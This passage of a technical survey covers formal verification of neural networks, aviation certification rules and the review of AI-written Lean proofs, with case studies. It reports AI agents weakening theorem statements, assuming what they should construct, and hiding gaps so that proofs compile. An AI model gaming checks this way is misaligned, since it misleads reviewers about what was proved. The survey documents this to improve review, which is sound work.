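The requirement, which Ducoffe and colleagues call very permissive, can also be too strict. Suppose the true stress in some part were the difference between two loads, 200 and 160, giving a stress of 40. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 210 − 152 = 58, an increase of 45%. A network that reproduced the physics perfectly would then violate the requirement. Reviewers could test for this by applying the same changes to the original simulation. If the simulation also violates the requirement,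 the requirement is wrong.

A stable prediction can still be wrong, so structural engineers also have to compare the network's predictions with the simulation, and the simulation with measurements on real parts.

### Formal analysis of ordinary aircraft software

Aviation already has rules for combining proof with review. Developers of airborne software follow the standard DO-178C, which sets objectives for requirements, code and tests. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them meet some of those objectives with formal analysis instead of conventional reviews or tests. In *DO-333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller illustrated this on a two-channel flight guidance system, using theorem proving, model checking (an automated search through a system's possible states) and abstract interpretation.

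A developer who writes in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, can attach a contract to each function that states what the function must achieve. If the tools prove the contract for all inputs, unit tests of that function become unnecessary. Military Embedded Systems points out that DO-333 then adds objectives of its own, which developers can meet with a combination of formal verification and reviews. These replace the measurement of how much code the tests have run. Developers must show that:

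- the analysis covers each requirement completely
- the set of requirements is complete
- data does not flow between parts of the program in unintended ways
- the program contains no code without a purpose

Reviewers also have to confirm that the formal statements match the written requirements, that the method is sound and suitable, and that the assumptions are justified.

Some testing is still needed, because a proof about source code does not cover the compiler. Developers can run the integrated program with run-time contract checks switched on. If the compiler has changed the meaning of a function, its contract will very probably fail during these tests. They can then run the program again with the checks off and compare the outputs.

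DO-333 is difficult to apply to a network mainly because of the second objective on the list. Engineers can write a complete set of requirements for a flight guidance system, but nobody has done so for recognising a runway in a camera image, which is why a network learns that task from examples.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA has published guidance for networks but no binding rules yet. EASA (2026) lists its recent documents in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from the same month, reports on their progress. In the table, Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with them, and Level 3 systems may run with little or no human intervention.

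| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comment period ended in August 2026 |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026, with EASA's responses still to come in September |
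| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing machine-learning systems | Draft |

A further EASA proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The EU's AI Act relies mostly on aviation legislation to bring its requirements into civil aviation (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing ED-324/ARP6983 together. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting material, including example applications, is due in mid-2027.

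Aviation engineers assign each item a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version of the standard will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA will not initially accept networks at levels A and B either. In 2023 Cofer had proposed a route up to level A for small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Developers would have had to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data.

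The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the recommendation. The FAA and Collins chose this level D function as a trial and agreed on the evidence required, including a description of the operating domain, the training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the FAA did not take into account that the network was only one part of a larger program.

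The FAA is concerned that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. The FAA and Cofer also use the term "unintended behaviour" differently. The FAA uses it for what a network does when its input lies outside the operating domain, while Cofer also applies it to failures inside the domain, for example between training points. A proof over the whole domain could rule out many unintended behaviours in Cofer's sense but none in the FAA's, so an applicant has to establish which sense a regulator means.

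EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, such as "What should the system not be used for?" It also suggests that authorities decide which evidence they can review directly and which needs independent assessment. Few aviation authorities are likely to have staff who can read a VNN-LIB file, so this decision will often come up.

### Drafting specifications from plain language

Engineers have to translate a requirement such as "neither score may exceed 1.5" into a formal specification. Agogino and colleagues list NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) as one aid, and give examples for a whole system, for a component that contains a network, and for the network itself. Engineers write each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with a fixed sentence structure, and FRET converts it into a logical formula. The fixed structure removes many grammatical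 ambiguities, but an engineer can still write a clear sentence that expresses the wrong requirement.

Language models can draft specifications from ordinary English, which is more convenient but adds the risk of a faulty translation. Some faults are easy to overlook. Suppose the toy network's two neurons are its outputs, and neither may exceed 1.5. A VNN-LIB file must describe a counterexample, and a drafter, human or machine, might write:

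```
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
(assert (> Y[1] 1.5))
```

Both lines look right. But separate assertions must all hold at once, so the verifier searches for an input that pushes both outputs above 1.5. That would require x1 to exceed 1.5, which is outside the permitted square, so the verifier correctly answers UNSAT. The requirement is nevertheless false, because the first output is 2 at x1 = x2 = 1. The correct file joins the conditions with "or":

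```
(assert (or (> Y[0] 1.5) (> Y[1] 1.5)))
```

The Airbus requirement has an upper and a lower limit for each of 81 outputs, so a network can break it in 162 ways, and a specification has to include them all.

Reviewers can test the specification as well as read it. They can take an input that clearly breaks the requirement, such as x1 = x2 = 1, and check that it satisfies the file's description of a counterexample. This input doesn't satisfy the first version, which exposes the mistake. They can also check that the input region contains at least one recorded case. If a typing error makes the region empty, the result is UNSAT for every property of every network. They can also run the verifier with the specification on a deliberately faulty network and confirm that the network is rejected.

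How much checking a drafting tool needs depends on how people use its output. EASA's conference paper proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for use, if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. When human review replaces qualification, the reviewer's reliability is critical, and EASA warns that people may trust AI systems too much.

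The violations of property 2 and the stress limits at Airbus show that experts can write requirements that need correction, but these cases do not show how many errors reviewers miss. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors in a set of network specifications, give the set to several reviewers, and count the errors each reviewer missed and the correct specifications each one rejected. Comparing reviewers who only read the files with reviewers who also ran test inputs would show how much the mechanical checks help.

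## Expert review of machine-written formal proofs

AI systems now write formal proofs too long for anyone to read in full. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis published in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines. A reader can skip nearly all of them because the kernel of the theorem prover Lean checks every step, but the kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people conflate when they call a proof verified: whether each step follows, whether the formal statement means the same as the informal question, and whether the result matters. Only the first can be checked mechanically, so expert reviewers of formal proofs now concentrate on the statement.

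### Checking a statement step by step

In Lean, the safety property of the toy network could look like this:

```
def toy (x1 x2 : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  max 0 (x1 + x2) + max 0 (x1 - x2)

theorem toy_safe (x1 x2 : ℝ)
    (h1 : -1 ≤ x1 ∧ x1 ≤ 1) (h2 : -1 ≤ x2 ∧ x2 ≤ 1) :
    toy x1 x2 ≤ 2.5 := by
```

The proof follows the last line and can be any length. The reviewer has to check these lines and everything they refer to.

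The theorem statement should be fixed before work on the proof begins. Somebody writes it in a Lean file, with the word `sorry` in place of the proof. SafeVerify, a tool listed in Reservoir, Lean's package index, later checks that the finished file proves the theorems as first stated. Without such a check, an AI agent that cannot prove a theorem may weaken it. For example, if an agent raised the limit from 2.5 to 4, the proof would be easier and Lean would still accept it. A fixed statement can still be wrong, however. The system that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *M2F* turned 479 pages of mathematics into 153,853 lines of Lean. It froze the statements before it completed the proofs, but it had accepted them on the compiler's feedback alone, so it could have frozen a wrong one.

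The theorem mentions `toy`, so the reviewer reads its definition, then whatever that mentions, down to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose definitions many people have already examined. With ℤ (whole numbers) instead of ℝ (real numbers), the theorem would cover only nine points of the square. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For example, dividing by 0 gives 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers.

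A reviewer can run `#print axioms toy_safe` to list every axiom the proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, and any other axiom needs an explanation. For example, a file could declare as an axiom that `toy` never exceeds 2.5, then cite that axiom as the proof. The command `native_decide`, which proves a claim by running compiled code, is a less obvious case. It adds an axiom that requires trusting the whole Lean compiler. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that bugs in this code have led to proofs of false statements.

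Reviewers can search a proof for the placeholder `sorry`, which normally triggers a warning and appears in the list of axioms as `sorryAx`. But before Lean 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` command could hide the gap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the bug affected at least three proofs claimed for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

**Tests for trivial statements.** Contradictory assumptions make any theorem provable, just as an empty input region makes every query UNSAT. If `h1` read `1 ≤ x1 ∧ x1 ≤ -1`, Lean would accept a proof that `toy` never exceeds −100. Finding one input that meets every assumption, such as x1 = x2 = 0, rules out a contradiction. Reviewers can also tighten the claim until it should fail. With a limit of 1.9, the theorem is false because y can reach 2, so a successful proof would reveal a fault in the statement.

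Lean can export a proof for other programs to check independently. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of such checkers, includes programs written in Rust, C++, Haskell and C#. A separate checker also helps protect against what the mathematician Terence Tao calls malicious metaprogramming, in which code in the proof file interferes with Lean. Tao adds that subtle errors in the statement are a particular risk when an AI system has written both the statement and the proof.

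A computer can do most of this work. Deciding whether the definitions express the intended claim takes someone who knows the subject.

### WitCert: a wrong formula for a language model's memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a cache of numbers for every earlier token. With long texts, this cache can take up more memory than the model's parameters, so engineers compress it, for example by rounding each number to 8 bits. Compression alters the model's attention, a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. In *WitCert*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute an upper limit on this change while the model runs. They measure the change as total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in the attention weights.

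Outside reviewers twice showed that a certificate formula in this project was false. According to Wei and colleagues, this happened both times because the written statement differed from the one that holds.

They describe one unsound formula in full. Let εₜ be the error that compression causes in the score of token t, and let cₜ be a known limit on the size of that error. Let c̄ be the average of the limits, weighted by the compressed attention, and c_max the largest of them. The formula was:

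- total variation ≤ ½ · e^(2·c_max) · (average of |cₜ − c̄| + c̄ · (e^(c_max) − 1))

Contrary to the reasoning behind the formula, attention can shift noticeably even if every token has about the same error limit, because cₜ limits only the size of an error, and errors can have opposite signs. Suppose two tokens each have half the attention and an error limit of 0.1. If one score is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the total variation is about 0.0498. The formula gives 0.0064, which is too small by a factor of 7.8.

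This formula had passed 32,256 numerical checks despite its error, because the checks compared the average change over a batch of queries with the average limit. Checking one query at a time exposed the error immediately.

The replacement uses A, the weighted average of e^(cₜ). An error can change a token's weight by a factor of at most e^(cₜ) directly, and by a further factor of at most A when the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. Averaging over the tokens gives:

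- total variation ≤ ½ · (A² − 1)

In the example, this limit is 0.111, which is above the true value. Wei and colleagues proved the new bound in Lean and tested it on 500,000 cases designed to break it.

They also stopped copying theorems into the paper by hand. A script now prints each statement from the compiled Lean files, along with the axioms its proof uses, so an unproved statement cannot appear. The list contains 4 core theorems and 30 supporting lemmas, whose proofs use no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

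A reader still has to connect the printed statements to the claims in the text. For example, the core theorem about random rounding is that sinh x ≤ x·e^(x²/6) for every x ≥ 0, which contains no reference to rounding or probability. The paper connects this inequality to rounding by calculating that if a rounding error X is equally likely to be anywhere between −a and a, the average of e^(λX) is sinh(λa)/(λa).

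The proofs also don't show that the software meets their assumptions. When the program rounded with a 32-bit scale factor but stored a 16-bit copy, 1,639 errors exceeded the theorem's bound. Tests found this problem, which Lean could not have detected. Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem bounds the change in attention at one point in the model, not the effect on the finished text.

### OpenAI's ten proofs

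Most other evidence about reviewing AI-written proofs comes from mathematics and conventional software, so it applies to neural networks only by analogy. A famous conjecture has an agreed meaning and sometimes a definition in Mathlib, but an engineering requirement such as "keep a safe distance" usually has neither, so its formal version may be harder to judge even if it is short.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs by an internal model. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements at 55.6 KB, so the machine-checked proofs were 379 times the size of the statements that people had to read.

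The small part was still hard to review. It contained 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written for them, each of which a reviewer has to compare with the standard meaning. The file on the closest vector problem, which is to find the nearest point of a lattice, has its own definitions of Turing machines and NP. The file on Connes's rigidity conjecture, a question about infinite groups, has only 223 lines, but Kallel and El Louadi estimate that checking it would take days for a specialist who also reads Lean fluently, and few such people exist. OpenAI's records listed the whole development as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI agent had reviewed the statements and no human specialist had.

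A critique of the Connes result soon claimed that the groups in the proof lacked a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other readers found an apparent mistake in it. Its text also seemed to be machine-generated. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the Lean statement includes the disputed property with its standard definition. If so, the kernel had already checked that the groups have this property, and the remaining doubts must concern the other definitions.

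*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results. No confirmed error in a main result survived, but the assessments varied in depth. The Connes result had only one assessment, and a reviewer of another result asked for major revisions because some steps were too compressed to check. Another mathematician, with help from an AI model, later also refuted Connes's conjecture, but with a single pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family.

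### An author's audit in the MIP* = RE formalisation

MIP* = RE is a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents under human supervision formalised a central part of its proof in 63 days, writing all 126,367 lines of Lean.

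Reviewers rejected many statements whose proofs had compiled. On 29 April only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`, but 114 of the 283 target statements and definitions were not yet fully formalised. Agents had sometimes assumed that an object existed when they should have constructed it. This allowed one proof to compile but left the missing work for another. Three early drafts show how misleading a successful compilation could be:

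- A lemma required projectors (a type of quantum measurement) close to a given measurement. The draft accepted a projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space.
- An equation connected a sum over the edges of a graph to a matrix expression. The draft defined the sum as that expression, which made the equation true by definition.
- Another lemma had to construct a measurement with certain properties. The draft assumed those properties.

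Restoring the intended statements raised the number of placeholders from one to ten, because it exposed work the assumptions had hidden. Lu and colleagues also wrote a scanner that flags declarations whose names suggest unproved assumptions. Run on older versions of the project, it flagged 63 declarations on 6 May and none from 11 May.

The project's record contains 21,651 comments and reports from people and automated reviewers, of which 55% concern the mathematics and its agreement with the paper. At the end, one of the original paper's authors compared the main theorem statements and corrections with the published mathematics. That author and the rest of the team also reviewed the definitions, down to Lean's basic ones. Some mismatches turned out to be mistakes in the original paper, including errors in two conditions of its main theorem, so the reviewers could not simply treat the published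 text as correct.

### Defective statements in benchmarks

Researchers test AI provers on collections of theorem statements, and many of these contain faults too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a machine-checked result confirmed a defect, such as a false theorem or assumptions that contradict each other.

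These numbers do not give an error rate, because many variants contain the same problems. The checks also miss statements that are sensible but differ from the original question. For example, the Lean version of one linear algebra exercise left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. In another problem, the assumptions required that no number smaller than N be a period of a sequence. But 0 is always a period, so the assumptions were impossible to satisfy and any conclusion followed from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defects could raise or lower an AI prover's score.

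### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after working on it with the company's model Claude. The proof is far longer than OpenAI's ten proofs, but its statement was easier to audit because Mathlib already defined the hypothesis.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that Alpöge's theorem uses this definition, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Sutherland also compiled all 175,187 files, checked that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and ran several independent checkers. One accepted the proof in about 3 minutes and another in about 28. To test the statement further, Sutherland used the theorem to prove other claims known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

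Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the day after the proof's release. According to the article, two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They checked an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

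The review established that the theorem is true before anyone fully understood why. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments. Mathematicians are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations.

### Signal's encryption code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved certain security properties of the compiled version of libsignal, the library that implements the encryption in the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is that earlier messages stay protected if someone later breaks into a device. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proof depends on some 26,000 lines that describe the requirements and the machine, and people have to trust those lines.

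The work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the proof and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). If that means 1% of the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to examine, and they may never have seen faults that the agents overlooked. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. This is encouraging, but two known bugs are too few to show how many faults the process would miss.

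Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the researchers spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs. The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic components work, and it doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app, which could still copy messages before encrypting them.

Smaller software projects divide the work in a similar way. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which covers a widely used compression library, agents wrote and repaired the proofs. They could also suggest changes to the specifications, but a person had to approve each change before it took effect. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a team that looked for mistakes in its formal specifications by comparing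 them with the written standards, testing them, and proving general properties of them.

This table compares the amount of machine-checked material with what people had to judge:

| Project | Machine-checked | For people to judge | Who reviewed the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten proofs | 20.6 MB | 55.6 KB, with 218 special definitions | An AI agent before release |
| MIP* = RE component | 126,367 lines | Main theorems and the definitions behind them | An author of the original paper, with the project team |
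| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | Main theorems, including one already defined in Mathlib | Sutherland and the Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Signal | 6.5 million lines | About 26,000 lines | Human experts, with agents flagging other parts |

The number of lines is a poor guide to the effort a review requires. A familiar definition from Mathlib takes little work to check, but a few hundred lines of new definitions can take a specialist days.

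### Can AI reviewers replace experts?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that the final judgement of whether a formal statement matches an informal question must always be a human one. To check the match, a program would need a formal version of the question, which somebody would then have to check against the original, and so on.

The argument shows that a proof checker cannot determine what a statement ought to mean. It is less convincing against AI reviewers in general, because a language model can compare a statement with ordinary prose, as a person does. Whether the model's judgement is good enough then depends on how often it is wrong.

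A more practical objection is that AI systems may make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty statements. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 1% of faulty statements will get past both. If their mistakes are identical, 10% will, and the second review will add only false confidence. The risk is greatest when one copy of a model writes a statement and another reviews it.

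Some projects try to make the reviews more independent. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), agents based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reviewed each other's work, and the human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Models from different companies are still trained on much of the same text, so their errors may overlap.

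Wei and colleagues worried that their three implementations of the formula shared a mistake, because the same author had written all three. They added a fourth, written from the theorem statement without reference to the other code, and all four agreed. This makes a shared coding mistake unlikely, but a wrong theorem statement would have made the fourth implementation wrong too.

Reviewers can also share an error because they read the same faulty document. In one assessment of OpenAI's proofs, a reviewer reported a mistake in a formula about the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped the bar that marks failure, so the formula appeared to be about success. The reviewer withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. A second reviewer, human or AI, could have made the same mistake with the same extracted text.

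This incident also shows that expert review is fallible, and there are too few experts. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had agents produce research in several fields and estimated that fully reviewing a few weeks' output would take them months. They urge institutions to decide now how they will respond if AI review becomes as reliable as expert review. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are more cautious. They found language models useful for spotting differences in meaning that fixed rules miss, but still want people to confirm the findings.

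Responsibility is a separate issue from accuracy. Sienicki and Sienicki call an assessment human-accountable only if an identifiable person has checked the mathematics deeply enough to take responsibility for the verdict, even if an AI system did most of the analysis. By that standard, better AI reviewers could save experts much time, but someone would still have to understand the statement well enough to take that responsibility.

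## Language models and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Most language models are transformers, networks built around attention. Verifiers can prove that an ACAS Xu network meets a requirement for every input in a large region, but no one appears to have proved anything comparable about a whole modern language model. Existing proofs cover one piece of a model, a very small model, or a model's responses to a single prompt. Still, 17 researchers proposed in 2024 that the most powerful AI systems should come with such guarantees.

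### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer turns every token into a list of numbers z. An attention head then computes a weighted average over the tokens it attends to. Leaving out added constants, the head does this at token i:

- score of token j: sⱼ = zᵢᵀ·M·zⱼ
- weight of token j: aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)
- output: Σⱼ aⱼ·N·zⱼ

M and N hold trained weights. The second step, called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

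An attention score multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from another. A ReLU network can be split into finitely many linear cases by fixing each neuron's phase, but a product cannot. Suppose p and q each lie between −r and r. The best linear lower bounds on p·q are −r(p + q) − r² and r(p + q) − r². At p = q = 0, both bounds equal −r², although the product is 0. Splitting the ranges in half cuts this error to a quarter, but even a small language model has hundreds of numbers to split for each token.

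Softmax adds a second source of looseness if the verifier bounds each weight separately. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores each lie between −1 and 1, and both tokens contribute the value 1. The output is always 1 because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so the separate bounds only prove that the output lies between 0.24 and 1.76.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that the products make the problem hard and the softmax does not. If token i, the one doing the attending, can vary along with the others, finding the worst case is NP-hard with only two tokens. If token i is fixed, the exact worst case takes only polynomial time. Let hⱼ be what token j contributes to the output in the direction of interest. The output exceeds a limit b exactly when:

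- Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)·(hⱼ − b) > 0

When token i is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest b that the output can reach. When token i varies, it affects every score, so the verifier can't maximise the terms separately.

For the hard case, Ataei bounds the products and the softmax together with a generalisation of linear programming. On every head of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, this gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each certificate covers one head and only small changes to its input. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 blocks, with other layers in between, so a proof about the whole model would still have to combine all the heads and layers.

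### Small vision transformers

The two vision transformers in the 2025 competition classify small photographs by cutting each into patches and treating the patches as tokens. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the first network has two layers and divides each photograph into 4 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The second has three layers and uses 16 patches, each 8 pixels wide. The networks have three attention heads each, and they classify about 60% and 62% of unchanged images correctly. α,β-CROWN settled 125 of the 200 queries on these networks, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255.

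The α,β-CROWN team also made the networks easier to verify. Transformers normally rescale each token by an amount that depends on the token itself, which adds another nonlinear step. The team replaced this with batch normalisation, which is linear after training.

Some of the image generators in another benchmark, cGAN, also contain vision transformers. Each generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined network has only five inputs.

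### safeNLP and the embedding gap

safeNLP is the competition's benchmark for language, but its queries do not concern a language model. An existing model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning. A small network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden ReLU neurons then puts the embedding into one of two classes. The verifier receives only this small network.

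One of the two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. EU law requires chatbots to answer these honestly, so a chatbot first has to recognise them. The other dataset covers medical questions, where bad advice could hurt someone. Variants of each sentence were made by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. All the variants were then embedded, and the property is that every point in the smallest box around the embeddings gets the right class.

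A box of embeddings is not the same as a set of sentences, however. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 30, and the variants of "Are you a robot?" fell between 0.2 and 0.6 on the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. Three things could go wrong:

- "Is there a human typing this?" might land at (0.7, 0.5), outside the box, so the proof would not cover it.
- "Do you own a robot?" might land at (0.5, 0.7), inside the box. A proof would then guarantee that the network misclassifies it.
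- The verifier might find a counterexample at a point that no sentence produces.

Every point in a box around an image is at least a possible picture, apart from rounding to whole brightness levels, but for text someone has to show that the embedding model, Sentence-BERT, puts sentences with the same meaning inside the box and other sentences outside it. Sentence-BERT is a far larger network than the one in the proof.

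### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Verifiers normally use no information about how a network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such information makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They proved lower limits on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, rather than robustness around chosen examples.

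The simplest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. This was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks attend much more strongly to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37.

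They used this structure in two steps. Because attention is an average, a network that is right on certain simple inputs must be right on mixtures of them. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof only needs to check inputs that keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 25, and contain at most one other number from the list. This is the "cubic" proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number range. The shorter proofs also group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them.

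| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with two parts of the network simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. With even fewer operations, the proved accuracy drops quickly.

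The averaging trick in the last row addresses a common way that proofs lose precision. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f + g, where f = y, g = −y, and y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 10 = −10. If the proof first moves the part of g that depends only on y into f, the two terms cancel and the bound is exact. Someone who knows which parts of the network vary with which numbers can see where this is worth doing.

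The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small part of the weights that their explanation leaves out. The noise barely affects the network's answers, but a proof has to cover the worst way the errors from different matrices could combine. When they simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made it too loose to prove anything.

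Later work extended the method to other parts of a transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a layer of ordinary neurons in a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. The layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles whose widths and heights come from the weights. A proof can use this to bound the layer's output without evaluating the layer on every input.

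People had to write these proofs by hand for each network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one from a crosscoder, a second model that breaks down the activity in many layers into a shared set of features. The proof goes through the layers in order, and the limit on the error at each layer is the previous limit times a factor K, plus whatever the features don't capture at that layer. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the limit reaches 102.3 after ten layers.

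In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the model's activity almost as accurately. The penalty makes each layer easier to describe, but the error still grows from layer to layer.

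### Programs and automata in place of transformers

Another approach is to prove properties of a simpler object that behaves like a transformer. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Other researchers have conjectured that C-RASP can express every language a transformer can learn from short texts and still recognise in longer ones.

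For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets match. It counts the opening and closing brackets so far at each position. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end. The empty string passes, while "][" fails at the first symbol even though its totals are equal.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and pass them to a model checker that uses SMT solvers. The checker can prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, whatever their length. Some such questions are undecidable, so the checker cannot always produce a result. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total on each of their benchmarks. The tool learns the program from examples of the task rather than extracting it from a transformer's weights, so a proof about the program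 does not show that any particular transformer behaves the same way.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) rewrite the attention of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates running totals. They then approximate that network by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states whose transitions have numerical weights. Standard algorithms can compare two such automata.

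As printed, the last formula in the rewriting step is wrong because it divides the running average by the total weight a second time. For a single token with value v and score s, it gives v/eˢ instead of v. Removing the second division corrects this. The running totals also depend on the last token, so each new token requires a new pass through the text.

A bigger problem is the size of the table used in the approximation, which has a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, texts of up to two tokens need more than 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues also give a test that needs only samples of a model's output and checks whether they come from roughly the same distribution as a given automaton's. Passing the test provides statistical evidence with a stated confidence, not a proof.

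### A proof about a 70-billion-parameter model

The largest language model with a proved property appears to be Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes a single prompt and bounds the probability that the model's response passes a check. The check can be any program that takes a finished response and always returns the same pass-or-fail result for it.

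BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished branch, runs the model once to get the probability of every next token, and adds the new branches. When a response is complete, BEAVER runs the check on it. If one response with probability 0.5 passes, another with probability 0.3 fails, and the remaining 0.2 is unexplored, the probability of a passing response is between 0.5 and 0.7. BEAVER can stop at any point, and its limits will still be correct.

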